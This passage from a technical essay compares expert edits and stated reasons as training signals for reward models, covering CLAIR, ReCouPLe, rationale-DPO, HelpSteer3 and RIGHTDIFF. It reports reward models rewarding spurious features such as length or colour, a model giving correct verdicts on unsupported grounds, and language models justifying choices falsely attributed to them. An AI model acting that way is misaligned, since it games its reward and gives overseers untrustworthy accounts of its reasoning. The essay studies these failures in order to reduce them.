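Kabalisa presents the dataset as ready for training reward models but has not trained any model on it, so its value for training is untested. Kabalisa plans to run fine-tuning experiments once it reaches 5,000 to 10,000 records. The reasoning in each record also comes from the model that produced the original label. The reviewer corrected the label without marking the faulty step or writing down a reason, so the records contain the argument that led to a wrong label but don't show where it went wrong. The dataset is proprietary and Kabalisa is offering licences for it, which makes it harder for other researchers to check these figures.

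### Fewer differences to explain

The other main argument for edits does not depend on counting bits. A draft and its edited version are usually nearly the same, so few features can explain why one is better. Researchers call such pairs minimally contrastive. The effect is easiest to see in a simple reward model that adds up weighted features, such as the length of a record, the number of headings and whether the dose fits the label. If $\phi$ is the list of features and $w$ the list of weights, the difference between two scores is

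$$r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l) = w \cdot \big(\phi(x,y_w) - \phi(x,y_l)\big)$$

Any feature with the same value in both versions cancels out of the comparison. The change from 5 mg to 2.5 mg therefore has almost no effect on the weights for length or headings. A pair of separately written records would also shift those weights, in favour of whatever the better record happened to have. Much the same reasoning applies to a neural network, although it has no fixed list of features.

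A reward model trained on ordinary preference data can easily learn the wrong reason why one answer was preferred to another. In *DynaCF*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on a public preference dataset and tested them on RM-Bench, whose hardest pairs set a correct but plain answer against a wrong one with a more impressive presentation. A four-billion-parameter model picked the correct answer in 91.3% of the easy pairs but only 41.3% of the hard ones, worse than guessing. The researchers then made superficial changes to the preferred answers in the training data, such as to their formatting or wordiness, and gave less weight to the pairs for which these changes shifted the model's scores most. Accuracy on the hard pairs rose to 50.0%, which is still no better than chance. When an expert's edit leaves the presentation unchanged, presentation can't explain why the edited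 version was preferred.

### Revisions against fresh answers

*Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known test of minimal contrast. The researchers tried to improve Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model at the time, using 32,000 prompts. In their method, CLAIR (Contrastive Learning from AI Revisions), the small model writes an answer and a stronger model, GPT-4-turbo, improves it while copying everything that needs no correction. The revision becomes the preferred answer and the original becomes the rejected one. For comparison, they built three more datasets from the same prompts. After filtering, each of the four datasets had between 29,000 and 32,000 pairs.

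| Dataset | How each pair arises | Word overlap | Edit distance | Gain with DPO | Gain with best method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLAIR | Llama's answer and GPT-4-turbo's revision of it | 43% | 1,108 | +0.55 | +7.65 (APO-zero) |
| On-policy judge | Two answers by Llama, with GPT-4-turbo choosing | 39% | 1,258 | +4.00 | +4.65 (APO-zero) |
| Off-policy judge | Two answers by other models, already judged | 18% | 1,203 | +1.10 | +2.70 (APO-down) |
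| Stronger Preferred | Llama's answer and a fresh one by GPT-4-turbo | 24% | 1,607 | −5.00 | +2.45 (SFT) |

Word overlap is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) that both answers contain, divided by the number that at least one contains. Edit distance is in characters. The gains are in percentage points on MixEval-Hard, a set of difficult questions with known answers. Llama started at 41.45% on this set, and the gains are for the best of 18 versions of the model saved during training.

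The Stronger Preferred dataset tests whether CLAIR's gain simply reflects GPT-4-turbo's better answers. GPT-4-turbo also wrote this dataset's preferred answers, but from scratch instead of by revising a draft. Training on these pairs with DPO lowered the model's score by 5.00 points, while training on CLAIR raised it slightly. On a later version of the benchmark, the APO-zero method gained 5.95 points with CLAIR and lost 4.85 with Stronger Preferred, so good answers alone don't explain CLAIR's gain. The answers written from scratch helped most when the model was trained to imitate them with SFT, because SFT ignores the rejected answer and its incidental differences from the preferred one.

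Anchored preference optimization (APO), the companion method, addresses a weakness in DPO. DPO only widens the gap between the implicit scores of the two answers, so it can make a good answer less likely as long as the bad one falls faster. APO also fixes the direction in which each score should move. With $s$ for the implicit score, which starts at zero, its two versions are

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{zero}} = -\sigma\big(s(y_w)\big) + \sigma\big(s(y_l)\big), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{down}} = \sigma\big(s(y_w)\big) - \sigma\big(s(y_w) - s(y_l)\big)$$

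APO-zero makes the preferred answer more likely and the rejected one less likely. APO-down makes both less likely, but lowers the probability of the rejected answer more. It suits data in which even the preferred answers are worse than what the model already writes. APO-zero is the natural choice for a physician's corrections, because the edited record should be better than the model's draft.

CLAIR outperformed the on-policy judge data only with APO-zero. Under plain DPO it gained much less than the judge data, and on the later version of the benchmark the two were about equal. Even with APO-zero, CLAIR's average gain over the 18 saved versions was 2.93 points, the highest of all combinations but well below the best version's 7.65. Accuracy on one group of questions from the general-knowledge test MMLU also fell, from 43.7% to 39.0%.

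The revisions also changed a lot of text. On average, each differed from its draft by 1,108 characters, and the word overlap between them was only slightly higher than between two answers by the same model. In one example from the paper, GPT-4-turbo corrected a miscount of Parisian restaurants and also added a remark about the city's "iconic status as a culinary capital". A physician who fixes only the dose produces a much cleaner contrast, but D'Oosterlinck and colleagues did not test human edits.

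Researchers still disagree about whether the two answers in a pair should have the largest possible gap in quality or minimal differences (*Differential Information Distribution*, 2025). Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, varied the gap and the quality of the preferred answers separately. Better preferred answers with a similar gap raised the win rate on AlpacaEval by 7.1 to 8.7 points, while a wider gap with the same preferred answers added only 0.8 to 1.4. A small improvement on the draft therefore need not be a handicap for edits, but the edited version should be good, not merely better than a poor draft. The study measured the gap as a difference in quality scores, so it offers little evidence about how many features should differ.

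All these DPO and APO experiments trained language models directly. In *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) tested the idea on reward models. They had a language model identify the qualities that matter in an answer, such as factual accuracy, and rewrite the answer to be better or worse in one of them. They also calculated that, under idealised assumptions, a learner can recover the true reward from such pairs with an error that grows only logarithmically with the number of spurious features, so a thousand such features would be little worse than a hundred.

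The rewritten pairs worked best when combined with ties, which are pairs of answers attached to an unrelated question. The researchers trained the reward model to score the two answers equally, since neither was relevant. With both kinds of pairs, a Bradley-Terry reward model's accuracy on the RewardBench benchmark rose from 79.1% to 85.5%, and on its safety questions from 69.3% to 84.1%. In a comparison of variants, reward models trained without ties did worse than all those trained with them, probably because some spurious features change together with real improvements, as when a clearer answer is also longer. A physician who adds a missing warning creates the same ambiguity, since the warning also makes the answer longer. A language model made the changes here too, so the numbers may not carry over to edits by experts.

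### Human edits in translation

Translation offers large collections of human edits because people routinely correct machine translations before publication. Developers who train on these corrections usually ignore the machine's draft and treat the edited version as just another good translation. Berger and colleagues argue that this discards the editor's judgement about what was wrong with the draft. Editors are trying to improve the draft, so their edits also show that they prefer the new text.

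To test whether the draft is worth keeping, they used 7,000 edited translations from English into German, mostly of Wikipedia text, and 9,290 from English into Russian, from Microsoft's software documentation. Editors left 6.4% of the German drafts unchanged, compared with 56.7% of the Russian ones. The paper does not report the editors' qualifications. The researchers trained a multilingual language model, Tower-Base, in three ways: by SFT on the edited versions, by preference training on pairs of draft and edited version, and by SFT followed by preference training. For preference training, they used a method related to DPO that aims for a fixed gap between the two implicit scores instead of an ever larger one. The table gives quality scores from XCOMET-XXL, a neural network that rates translations.

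| Translations | English–German | English–Russian |
|---|---|---|
| Machine drafts in the dataset | 94.5 | 91.4 |
| Human edited versions | 97.0 | 93.8 |
| Tower-Base before training | 94.8 | 65.1 |
| After SFT | 97.0 | 93.6 |
| After preference training only | 97.2 | 72.9 |
| After SFT, then preference training with an added SFT term | 97.6 | 94.8 |

SFT alone brought the model roughly to the level of the human edits, and using the drafts as well added 0.6 points in German and 1.2 in Russian, both statistically significant gains. Preference training alone failed in Russian because the untrained model often translated its instructions instead of the text, and learning to prefer one translation over another did not fully fix that.

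SFT alone did not reliably teach the model to prefer the edited versions to the drafts. Training on the edited versions also made the faulty drafts more probable, although the model never saw them during SFT, because the two texts were so similar. In Russian, the drafts gained more than the edited versions. On Russian test pairs, the model assigned the edited version a higher probability than the draft 59.5% of the time before training and 57.2% after SFT, a difference that could be due to chance. After SFT and preference training, the share was 68.4%. The German figures were 57.8%, 61.7% and 69.3%. Even the best models rated the draft at least as probable as the edited version in almost a third of cases.

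These results support keeping the draft with its edited version. They do not show that edits are a better training signal than pairwise preferences, because nobody collected preferences on the same translations and the quality scores came from automatic metrics.

### Near neighbours and distant alternatives

The main objection to edits is a drawback of minimal contrast. Because an edit compares a draft with something very close to it, it may teach a model little about answers that are quite different. Suppose a lawyer fixes the citations and tightens the prose in a brief that rests on a weak legal theory. The edited brief is better, but the edit doesn't show that a brief with another theory would have been better still. Misra and colleagues acknowledge that users may improve a draft only partially and leave it far from the best answer. Pan and colleagues strengthen this objection by proving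 that DPO does not change the probability of a good answer if that answer cannot occur in the training data.

The theorem cannot hold exactly for a neural network, because all its answers depend on the same parameters. For example, the Russian drafts became more likely without appearing in training. Choices between two answers have the same problem when both answers come from one model. In the CLAIR experiment, two answers by Llama overlapped almost as much as a draft and its revision (39% against 43%), and two briefs from one drafting model may well share the weak theory.

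A more general reply is that small improvements add up if people keep making them. Shivaswamy and Joachims (2012), in *Online Structured Prediction via Coactive Learning*, studied systems whose users return a slightly better answer but rarely the best one, and gave corrections to machine translations as an example. Their learner shows the answer it currently rates highest, receives the improved version, and adds the difference between the two lists of features to its weights. Suppose that each improvement closes at least a share $\alpha$ of the gap in value between the answer shown and the best possible one. After $T$ rounds, the average loss in value compared with always giving the best answer is then at most

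$$\frac{2R\,\lVert w_* \rVert}{\alpha\sqrt{T}}$$

where $w_*$ contains the weights that describe what the user really values and $R$ limits the size of the feature lists. The loss shrinks towards zero although the learner may never see a best answer. Weaker edits make progress slower: if they close 10% of the gap instead of 50%, the same guarantee takes 25 times as many rounds.

The guarantee applies only if a weighted sum of features can express what the user values, and if people correct the learner's latest answers. A hospital that collects edits once and trains on them for years does not meet the second condition. In the lawyer's case, $\alpha$ may be close to zero, because polishing a brief closes little of the gap to one with a better legal theory.

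Misra and colleagues prove a similar result for language models. If an editor turns any draft into the best answer with probability at least $\gamma$, each round of editing reduces the distance to the ideal distribution of answers by at least a fraction $\gamma$. With $\gamma = 0.1$, at most 35% of the distance remains after ten rounds. But this assumption nearly rules out the critics' objection in advance, since they doubt that an editor would ever turn a weak theory into a strong one.

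Their experiments are more informative. A language model played a user with several hidden style preferences, such as brevity or a professional greeting, and edited drafts to satisfy either all of them (thorough edits) or a random few (partial edits). The researchers trained another model on the edits and measured how much editing its new drafts still needed to satisfy a thorough user. For emails, the untrained model's drafts needed edits amounting to 0.49 of their length. Training on partial edits reduced this to 0.45 with SFT and 0.34 with DPO, and DPO did no better with thorough edits. SFT teaches the model to copy the partly edited draft, whereas preference training can teach it which way the edit changed the draft, so that it goes further in that direction. DPO was much less successful on summaries, where training on partial edits reduced the figure only from 0.94 to 0.83, but adding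 an SFT term to the loss reduced it to 0.36.

Partial edits could add up in this experiment because the preferences were independent of each other. A user who shortened one email and fixed the greeting in another had shown the model both preferences. But a legal theory or a diagnosis affects the whole document, and correcting one sentence at a time may never lead to a different theory or diagnosis. In such cases, an expert could first choose between two drafts that take different approaches, then edit the better one to correct its details.

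## The case for stated reasons

Supporters of stated reasons argue that one sentence from an expert can rule out most of the wrong rules a reward model could infer from a choice or an edit alone. A reason should help most when every good answer in the training data shares some irrelevant property, because more choices of the same kind can't correct a model that has learned to reward that property.

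### A perfect fit to the wrong feature

*Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot arm that should pick up a box large enough to store toys. In every training comparison, the person prefers a large red box to a small blue one. A reward model that scores boxes by redness predicts these choices just as well as one that scores them by size. But if the choice is between a small red box and a large blue one, the redness model wrongly scores the small box higher.

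Researchers call this reliance on a spurious feature causal confusion. The Bradley-Terry loss cannot prevent it. Let $a$ be 1 for a large box and 0 for a small one, let $b$ be 1 for red and 0 for blue, and let the reward be $w_a a + w_b b$. In training, the scores of the two boxes always differ by $w_a + w_b$, so the loss depends only on that sum. Weights of (4, 0), (0, 4) and (2, 2) all give a loss of 0.018. If the colours are swapped, the difference becomes $w_a - w_b$. A model with weights (4, 0) then scores the large box higher, one with (0, 4) scores the small box higher by the same margin, and one with (2, 2) scores them equally. More training pairs of large red and small blue boxes would not help to choose between these models.

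Hwang and colleagues reproduced the problem in simulation. A robot had to pick up, push, place or pull the larger of two cubes, and within each task the larger cube always had the same colour during training. A Bradley-Terry model for the picking task, which received the cubes' sizes, colours and positions as numbers, ranked 98.0% of test pairs correctly with the familiar colours and 54.0% after a colour swap. When models received camera images instead, the swap reduced accuracy from 83.3% to 16.7% on picking and from 100% to 5.3% on pulling, so these models relied mostly on colour.

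Text rarely contains such a perfect coincidence, but a partial one can also mislead a reward model, especially if the labels are noisy. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) trained reward models on a public dataset of conversations after reversing some of the labels. Reversing 10% of them lowered accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points, a change few developers would notice. Yet the correlation between an answer's length and its score rose from 0.16 to 0.22, and it reached 0.29 with 30% reversed. The models seem to rely more on length when the labels carry less information about quality.

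### Turning a sentence into a direction

Hwang and colleagues' method, ReCouPLe, uses the reason to separate the feature that matters from those that merely accompany it. A language model turns the task description ("pick up the larger cube") and the reason ("the cube is larger") into embeddings $\theta$ and $\psi$, long lists of numbers that represent the meaning of each text. A second network, the only part that training changes, turns the robot's recorded movements $\tau$ into an embedding $\phi(\tau)$ of the same length. The reward is the dot product of the movement and task embeddings, $r(\tau) = \phi(\tau) \cdot \theta$.

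The method then projects the movement embedding onto the reason. One part of it points in the direction of $\psi$ and the remainder is at right angles to it:

$$\phi_{\parallel} = \frac{\phi \cdot \psi}{\lVert\psi\rVert^2}\,\psi, \qquad \phi_{\perp} = \phi - \phi_{\parallel}$$

Multiplying each part by $\theta$ splits the reward in the same way, into $r_{\parallel}$, which the reason explains, and $r_{\perp}$, which it does not. With $\tau_w$ for the preferred movements and $\tau_l$ for the rejected ones, the main terms of the loss are

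$$-\log \sigma\big(r_{\parallel}(\tau_w) - r_{\parallel}(\tau_l)\big) + \lambda\,\big(r_{\perp}(\tau_w) - r_{\perp}(\tau_l)\big)^2$$

The first term is the usual Bradley-Terry loss, applied only to the aligned part of the reward. The second term pushes the remaining part towards the same value for both options. Another term stops the aligned part from absorbing the whole reward.

Suppose the embeddings have two numbers, with $\psi = (1, 0)$ and $\theta = (1, 1)$. A network that encodes only colour might represent handling the red cube as (0, 2) and handling the blue one as (0, 0). The total rewards differ by 2, so an ordinary Bradley-Terry model would predict the choice with 88% confidence and have little left to learn. In ReCouPLe the aligned rewards are equal, so the first term is 0.69, and the second term is $4\lambda$. If the network instead represents handling the large cube as (2, 0)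 and handling the small one as (0, 0), the first term falls to 0.13 and the second to zero.

In this scheme, a network could encode the cube's colour in the first number and get the same low loss, because the formula doesn't connect the direction of "larger" with actual size. That connection has to come from training on several tasks. The larger cube is red in the picking task and blue in the placing task, but the reason is the same sentence in both, and size is the simplest feature that fits it each time. An expert's reason should therefore be most useful when it recurs in cases that otherwise differ, such as a remark about kidney function that physicians attach to both short and long records.

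The table shows how often reward models ranked pairs correctly after the colour swap, averaged over three training runs.

| Reward model | Pairs with a reason | Picking | Placing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, one task | None | 0.540 | 0.830 |
| Bradley-Terry, both tasks | None | 0.600 | 0.820 |
| Both tasks, reason as an extra loss term | All | 0.620 | 0.800 |
| ReCouPLe, both tasks | All | 0.820 | 0.940 |
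| ReCouPLe, both tasks | 50% | 0.767 | 0.947 |
| ReCouPLe, both tasks | 25% | 0.783 | 0.940 |

With reasons on only a quarter of the pairs, ReCouPLe scored 0.783 on picking, against 0.540 for the plain Bradley-Terry model. The model in the second row, which scored 0.600, is a fairer comparison because it learned from both tasks, as ReCouPLe did, but ReCouPLe's gain over it is still large. ReCouPLe did slightly better on picking with reasons on a quarter of the pairs than on half, which suggests that differences of a few points are noise.

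The third row matters for anyone who plans to collect reasons and decide later how to use them. This model was trained with a reason for every pair and learned to predict the choice from both the reason's direction and the task's, but it gained almost nothing. ReCouPLe also lost most of its advantage without the term that equalises the unexplained part of the reward. The benefit came from training the model not to explain the choice by anything other than the stated reason.

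More comparisons did not make up for missing reasons. On picking, the Bradley-Terry model for both tasks rose from 0.573 with 200 comparisons per task to 0.693 with 2,000. ReCouPLe scored 0.733 with 200 and 0.913 with 2,000. Its advantage was less consistent when the researchers trained on all four tasks together, and on pulling the model without reasons did better, at 0.907 against 0.860.

Software generated all of these reasons. In the first set of tasks, a script attached "the cube is larger" to every pair, so each reason was true, relevant and identically worded. Using 16 different wordings raised accuracy on picking to 0.867, which is encouraging for human text, but every paraphrase still named the right cube or its size. In a second set of tasks, the simulator's reward had known components, such as keeping a firm grip, and a program sampled one as the reason, favouring those that had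 contributed most to the preference. On a task that the models had not trained on, ReCouPLe scored 0.663, compared with 0.547 for the model without reasons. Hwang and colleagues acknowledge that human reasons may be noisy or expensive. Their results show how much correct reasons help a learner, and average reasons would probably help less.

Requiring everything else to be equal would also be too strict for many expert judgements. A physician may prefer record B mainly for its dose but also for its clearer follow-up plan. For such cases the researchers offer a looser version, in which the aligned part of the reward only has to explain more of the choice than the rest does. This version did worse than the strict one on the cubes, but better when reasons varied and background colour was the misleading feature. On one pushing task, it scored 0.793 after the colours were swapped, compared with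 0.713 for the strict version and 0.233 for plain Bradley-Terry.

### Asking about each field

A discharge record already has named fields, so an expert can point to the decisive one without writing a sentence that a language model has to interpret. Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, developed this approach for choices between mushrooms and between flights. They ask a person which of two mushrooms is better, and also which has the better colour, the better size and so on. The reward is a weighted sum of rewards for the individual features, and the loss combines both kinds of answer:

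$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\beta)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{choice}} + \beta \sum_j \mathcal{L}_{\text{feature } j}$$

Each term is a Bradley-Terry loss, and $\beta$ sets the balance between them. A physician comparing discharge records A and B might prefer B overall and for its dose, but prefer A for its follow-up plan. Training on the overall choice alone would also credit B's follow-up plan.

The method also uses what people leave out. If someone explains a choice by colour and shape, Peng and colleagues assume that weight did not matter, so the person would have made the same choice with the two weights exchanged. They add this hypothetical pair to the training data with the same label. With $k$ unmentioned features there are $2^k - 1$ such exchanges, so a physician who compares two records with 12 fields and mentions only the dose would produce up to 2,047 extra pairs. These pairs combine the preferred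 dose with every mixture of the other fields, so no other field can be mistaken for the cause of the preference.

A small edit achieves the same separation without imaginary pairs, so the technique is more useful for choices between separately written records.

In medicine, however, an expert's failure to mention a feature is weak evidence that it doesn't matter. A physician who has seen a dangerous dose may not bother to mention a missing allergy, and the method would then train the reward model to ignore allergies in that comparison. Fields also depend on each other. If one record lists apixaban twice daily and the other lists rivaroxaban, a related drug that most patients with atrial fibrillation take once daily, swapping only the frequencies makes both prescriptions wrong. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that their approach needs preferences that divide into features, and give the counterexample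 of a person who prefers a football to a basketball but has no separate opinion on bounciness, colour or size.

In their experiments, combining feature-level answers with imaginary pairs produced an accurate reward from fewer comparisons than choices alone, and did better than either component. A user study on the mushroom task found that the additional questions did not significantly increase people's effort. Judging a mushroom's colour takes no training, so the finding may not hold for reviewing a contract with 40 clauses.

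### Training a model to explain the choice

Reasons can also enter DPO. Just, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Data-Centric Human Preference Optimization with Rationales*, begin with the probability that a person makes a certain choice and gives a certain reason $e$ for it. By the rules of probability, it is a product:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l,\, e \mid x) = P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x)\; P(e \mid x,\, y_w \succ y_l)$$

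DPO already models the first factor. For the second, the researchers ask the language model why $y_w$ is better and take the probability that it would write $e$. The loss, which they call rationale-DPO, is then

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(s(y_w) - s(y_l)\big) - \gamma \log \pi(e \mid x,\, y_w \succ y_l)$$

where $s$ is DPO's implicit score and $\gamma$ sets the weight of the reason. The added term is ordinary supervised fine-tuning on the text of the reason. Unlike ReCouPLe, it does not require the scores to depend on what the reason mentions. A model could learn to write "the dose fits the patient's kidney function" and continue to favour record B for its length. The two terms influence each other only because the same network has to satisfy both.

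Training on rationales still had a considerable effect. Just and colleagues trained Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on up to 12,000 pairs from a public dataset and used GPT-4o to compare its answers with those of a model that had received only supervised fine-tuning. DPO levelled off at a win rate of about 60% with 9,000 pairs. Rationale-DPO reached that rate with 3,000 pairs and eventually exceeded 66%. Its answers were also much shorter, averaging 364 characters against DPO's 2,021, and it answered slightly more trivia questions correctly (35.7% against 34.9%). On a second dataset, where the preferred answers tended to be longer than the rejected ones, DPO got worse with more data, while rationale-DPO kept its advantage.

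In these 2024 results, adding reasons cut the number of pairs needed by two thirds, which is often described as saving two thirds of the data. But someone still has to write 3,000 reasons, and here Mistral wrote them itself, so the experiment added no human knowledge beyond the original labels. It shows that a model can learn more from a choice if it also has to put the difference between the answers into words. The study did not test whether an expert's words would add more.

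Bad reasons made the model much worse. When the researchers shuffled the reasons so that each was attached to the wrong pair, the model won fewer than 1% of comparisons against one trained on the original reasons. A model trained on reasons rewritten to mean the opposite won 10%. Developers who collect reasons from tired or careless raters could end up with a worse model than if they had collected none, though neither test compared these models with one trained by plain DPO, which uses no reasons.

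A less expected result was that general reasons, such as clarity or directness, raised the win rate faster than detailed ones. The mathematical analysis in the same paper points the same way. It limits the average gap between a model's error on its training data and on new data. With $n$ pairs and a constant $c$ that depends on the loss, the limits are

$$\text{without reasons: } \sqrt{\tfrac{2c^2}{n}\big(I(\theta;Z) + I(\theta;S \mid Z)\big)}, \qquad \text{with reasons: } \sqrt{\tfrac{2c^2}{n}\big(I(\theta;Z) + \delta + \eta\big)}$$

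$I(\theta;Z)$ is the information that the trained model $\theta$ retains about the labels, and $I(\theta;S \mid Z)$ is what it also memorises about the prompts and answers. With good reasons, two small numbers replace this second quantity: $\delta$ for what the model still memorises, and $\eta$ for how much the reasons vary once the label is known. But experts' reasons vary a lot. If physicians gave 1,000 different reasons equally often, $\eta$ would be at least 6.9 nats, while attaching the same stock phrase to every pair would reduce it to zero. The theory therefore favours repetitive reasons and gives little support for the specific ones ("creatinine 1.7, age 84") that make experts worth asking.

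### Reasons that another person acts on

In *HelpSteer3*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) at the chipmaker Nvidia collected reasons by having more than 7,000 annotators from over 80 countries write feedback on AI answers to everyday, scientific, programming and multilingual requests. Annotators for science and programming needed relevant qualifications, such as a degree in the field or experience as a software engineer. The dataset has no separate group of doctors or lawyers.

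Each annotator saw two answers to a request and wrote 2 to 10 sentences about each, beginning with a verdict from "not helpful" to "perfectly helpful". Three to five people reviewed every answer. The researchers kept the three reviews whose verdicts agreed most, because the outliers they inspected tended to be mistaken, and dropped cases where these three verdicts still differed widely. This left 81,642 answers with feedback. The rule removes careless reviews, but if one physician noticed a dangerous dose that four colleagues had missed, it would discard that physician's review too.

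Different annotators then edited the answers according to the feedback, which produced 14,461 edited answers for training. They skipped answers that most reviewers had found perfect or useless. Because the editors had not written the feedback themselves, each edit tested whether another person could understand it and act on it.

At first, many editors disagreed with the feedback and changed what they thought needed changing instead of following it. In one case, reviewers of an answer about destination weddings complained that some of its points were generic, such as the one about "unique experiences". An editor who followed the feedback deleted only that point. Another deleted it too, but also removed a paragraph on the local economy and added advice about prices and marriage law that nobody had asked for.

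The researchers examined such disagreements and found that the reviewers were right much more often than the editors. They suspect this is because an editor who accepts that an answer has a serious problem must then spend time fixing it, whereas a reviewer loses nothing by pointing it out. The bad edits shortened answers by 122 characters on average, while the good ones lengthened them by 33, and deleting is easier than writing. A physician who both explains and corrects an error has the same incentive to overlook problems that take a long time to fix.

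The researchers had the faulty edits redone. They also had each editor summarise the changes, and used a language model to compare these summaries with the feedback. They removed from each example any feedback that the summary did not address, so that the model in training would learn to act on all the feedback it received.

Even so, after supervised fine-tuning, the first editing model returned about 30% of answers unchanged, although the feedback named clear problems. Human editors keep most of a draft, so a model that copies the draft gets most words right. To stop this, Wang and colleagues used 3,274 original answers to train a reward model to prefer good edits to both bad edits and unchanged drafts. Reinforcement learning with this reward model eliminated the unchanged copies.

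They also tested whether the feedback helped by training an editing model on the same edits without it. On Arena Hard, a set of difficult requests where a language model grades the answers, the model with feedback scored 86.4 and the one without it scored 84.5. The unedited answers scored 85.0, so editing without feedback did not improve them. On the easier AlpacaEval, the model without feedback did better, at 67.4 against 64.4. This is modest evidence, since the margins of error on Arena Hard are about 1.5 points either way, but the pattern is plausible. It is easy to see how to improve a simple answer, while a difficult one needs someone to point out the fault. If so, feedback should be most valuable in specialised work.

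In the HelpSteer3 system, a trained model writes feedback to guide the revision of each new answer, and a conventional reward model selects the best result. The human reasons do not themselves improve the reward model's scores. But HelpSteer3 does show that people can write reasons specific enough for others to use, if someone checks the reasons for specificity.

### Whether people know their own reasons

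Psychologists have doubted since the 1970s that people can report why they made a choice. Wu recounts an experiment in which Nisbett and Wilson asked people to choose among four identical pairs of stockings. People chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost, yet none mentioned its position. They described differences in quality that did not exist. In later work by Johansson and colleagues, people chose the more attractive of two faces, received the other photograph by sleight of hand, and explained why they had chosen it. They noticed only 13% of the swaps, a failure psychologists call choice blindness.

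Wu tested whether it also affects people who label AI answers. Fifty participants from Prolific, a website that recruits paid research participants, each compared 20 pairs of answers. They had to be fluent in English and have a good record on the site, but needed no subject knowledge. In four of the 20 comparisons, the next page presented the rejected answer as the participant's choice and asked them to justify it. Participants did not object in 91% of these 200 cases, and 39 of the 50 missed all four swaps. Their reasons for answers they had rejected were as long as their reasons for answers they had chosen, and took as much time to write.

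One participant picked an answer that mentioned the planet Venus in explaining why people call Lucifer the morning star. The page then showed the other answer, which wrongly described Lucifer itself as a planet, and the participant praised it for its "specific and accurate information". A model trained on this reason would learn to reward a factual error.

The experiment shows that people can write a convincing reason for a judgement they never made, but not that the reasons for their real judgements are false. Some participants who missed a swap still gave reasons that matched their original choice, so they remembered something of it. Participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56.1% of the time, where guessing would give 50%, so their preferences may have been weak. In earlier studies that altered answers to moral and political questions, on which people presumably had firmer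 views, participants noticed more of the swaps, between a third and a half. A physician who has just reduced a dose because of a creatinine result would probably object if shown the opposite decision as their own, but Wu did not test professionals.

Annotators can also give reasons by marking the words in a text that support their label. *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* (2020) examined six datasets of such annotations. If the marked words were the real grounds for the label, a model should be able to predict it from those words alone. Some annotations failed this test, but the measures could also mislead, so a failure does not always mean that the annotator was wrong.

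For a reward model, it may not matter whether a stated reason accurately describes how the expert reached the judgement. An experienced physician may sense that 5 mg is wrong before recalling the criteria on the label, and then write them down as the reason. The criteria didn't prompt the judgement, but they are correct, and a model that learns them will judge the next patient well. Reasons are dangerous when they are neither the cause of the judgement nor a sound criterion. If the lawyers in JudgmentBench had explained their preference for longer documents with "more thorough analysis", ReCouPLe would have tied the reward to thoroughness, which a longer document easily appears to have. The bias towards length would have remained, but it would have looked like a legitimate criterion.

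Wu recommends that raters state their criteria before they commit to a choice. They could still apply the criteria badly, but they could no longer invent them to fit the answer they had picked. Attaching a reason to an edit also lets a reader check one against the other. For example, if the reason is about kidney function but the edit changes only the greeting, the mismatch indicates a mistake.

### Checking a reward model's reasons

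Some reward models write out their reasoning before giving a verdict, and these explanations can be made up after the fact too. Wu asked 15 language models to choose between two answers, then falsely told them they had chosen the other one. Nine of them almost always objected while their earlier explanation was still in the conversation. When the explanation was removed and only the choice remained, DeepSeek-R1 accepted the false claim 51.7% of the time, up from 1.5%, although six models still objected almost every time.

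Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *RIGHTDIFF*, try to ensure that a reward model's verdict rests on the right grounds. Their model first lists the differences between two answers and marks each as material or immaterial. Length and formatting count as immaterial unless the request specifies them. The model then turns the material differences into a short rubric, applies it to both answers, and names a winner. Training compares the listed differences and criteria with a set of reference points for the same pair. The reward is

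$$R = R_{\text{out}} \times \frac{1}{K} \sum_{(i,j)} s_{ij}$$

where $R_{\text{out}}$ is 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one, $K$ is the number of reference points, and $s_{ij}$ is a score between 0 and 1 for how well the model's claim $i$ expresses point $j$. If there are four points and the model expresses one fully and another by half, a correct verdict earns 0.375. A wrong verdict earns nothing, however good the analysis sounds. Each claim can match only one point, which prevents a vague remark from counting several times, and claims beyond the number of reference points do not count.

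The most useful result is the comparison with ordinary training, which rewards only correct verdicts. When Chen and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model this way, its reasoning got worse, even though it still got most verdicts right. The share of its verdicts that were right without matching grounds rose from 11.5% to 21.6%, and its accuracy on RM-Bench, which compares plain correct answers with polished wrong ones, fell from 73.5% to 71.8%. With the full reward, the share that were right without matching grounds dropped to 5.1% and accuracy rose to 76.1%.

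The team also built a test from HelpSteer3 pairs on which the human raters had agreed. Training on verdicts alone barely changed accuracy (from 74.5% to 75.1%), but the share of reference points the model recovered fell from 68.3% to 54.1%. The full method reached 77.7% accuracy and recovered 79.6% of the points.

Chen and colleagues overstate the human contribution when they describe these points as the reasons that people actually use. A large Qwen model wrote the reference points for training, and the researchers kept them if the model's verdict matched the dataset's label and its quotations appeared word for word in the answers. A newer Qwen model wrote those for the HelpSteer3 test. Since training rewards agreement with one Qwen model and the test measures agreement with another, some of the improvement in recall may reflect a shared way of describing differences. This problem does not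 affect the gain on RM-Bench, which checks only whether the trained model picks the correct answer.

The same reward would work with reference points written by physicians, which would be needed only for training. The reinforcement learning stage used 5,000 comparisons, chosen because the model got them right in only some of its attempts. A hospital could ask its physicians to explain a few thousand such cases and collect choices or edits without explanations for the rest. But the reward model would learn to reproduce whatever the physicians wrote, including any reasons they made up after deciding.

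## How to train on an edit without punishing the text it kept

The physician who corrected the apixaban dose changed nothing else in the discharge record, so the draft and the edited version share almost every token. A training method that treats the whole draft as a bad answer will also affect the text that the physician accepted.

A language model's probability for a record is the product of its probabilities for the individual tokens, each given the chart and the text so far. DPO compares the logarithms of two such products, which are sums:

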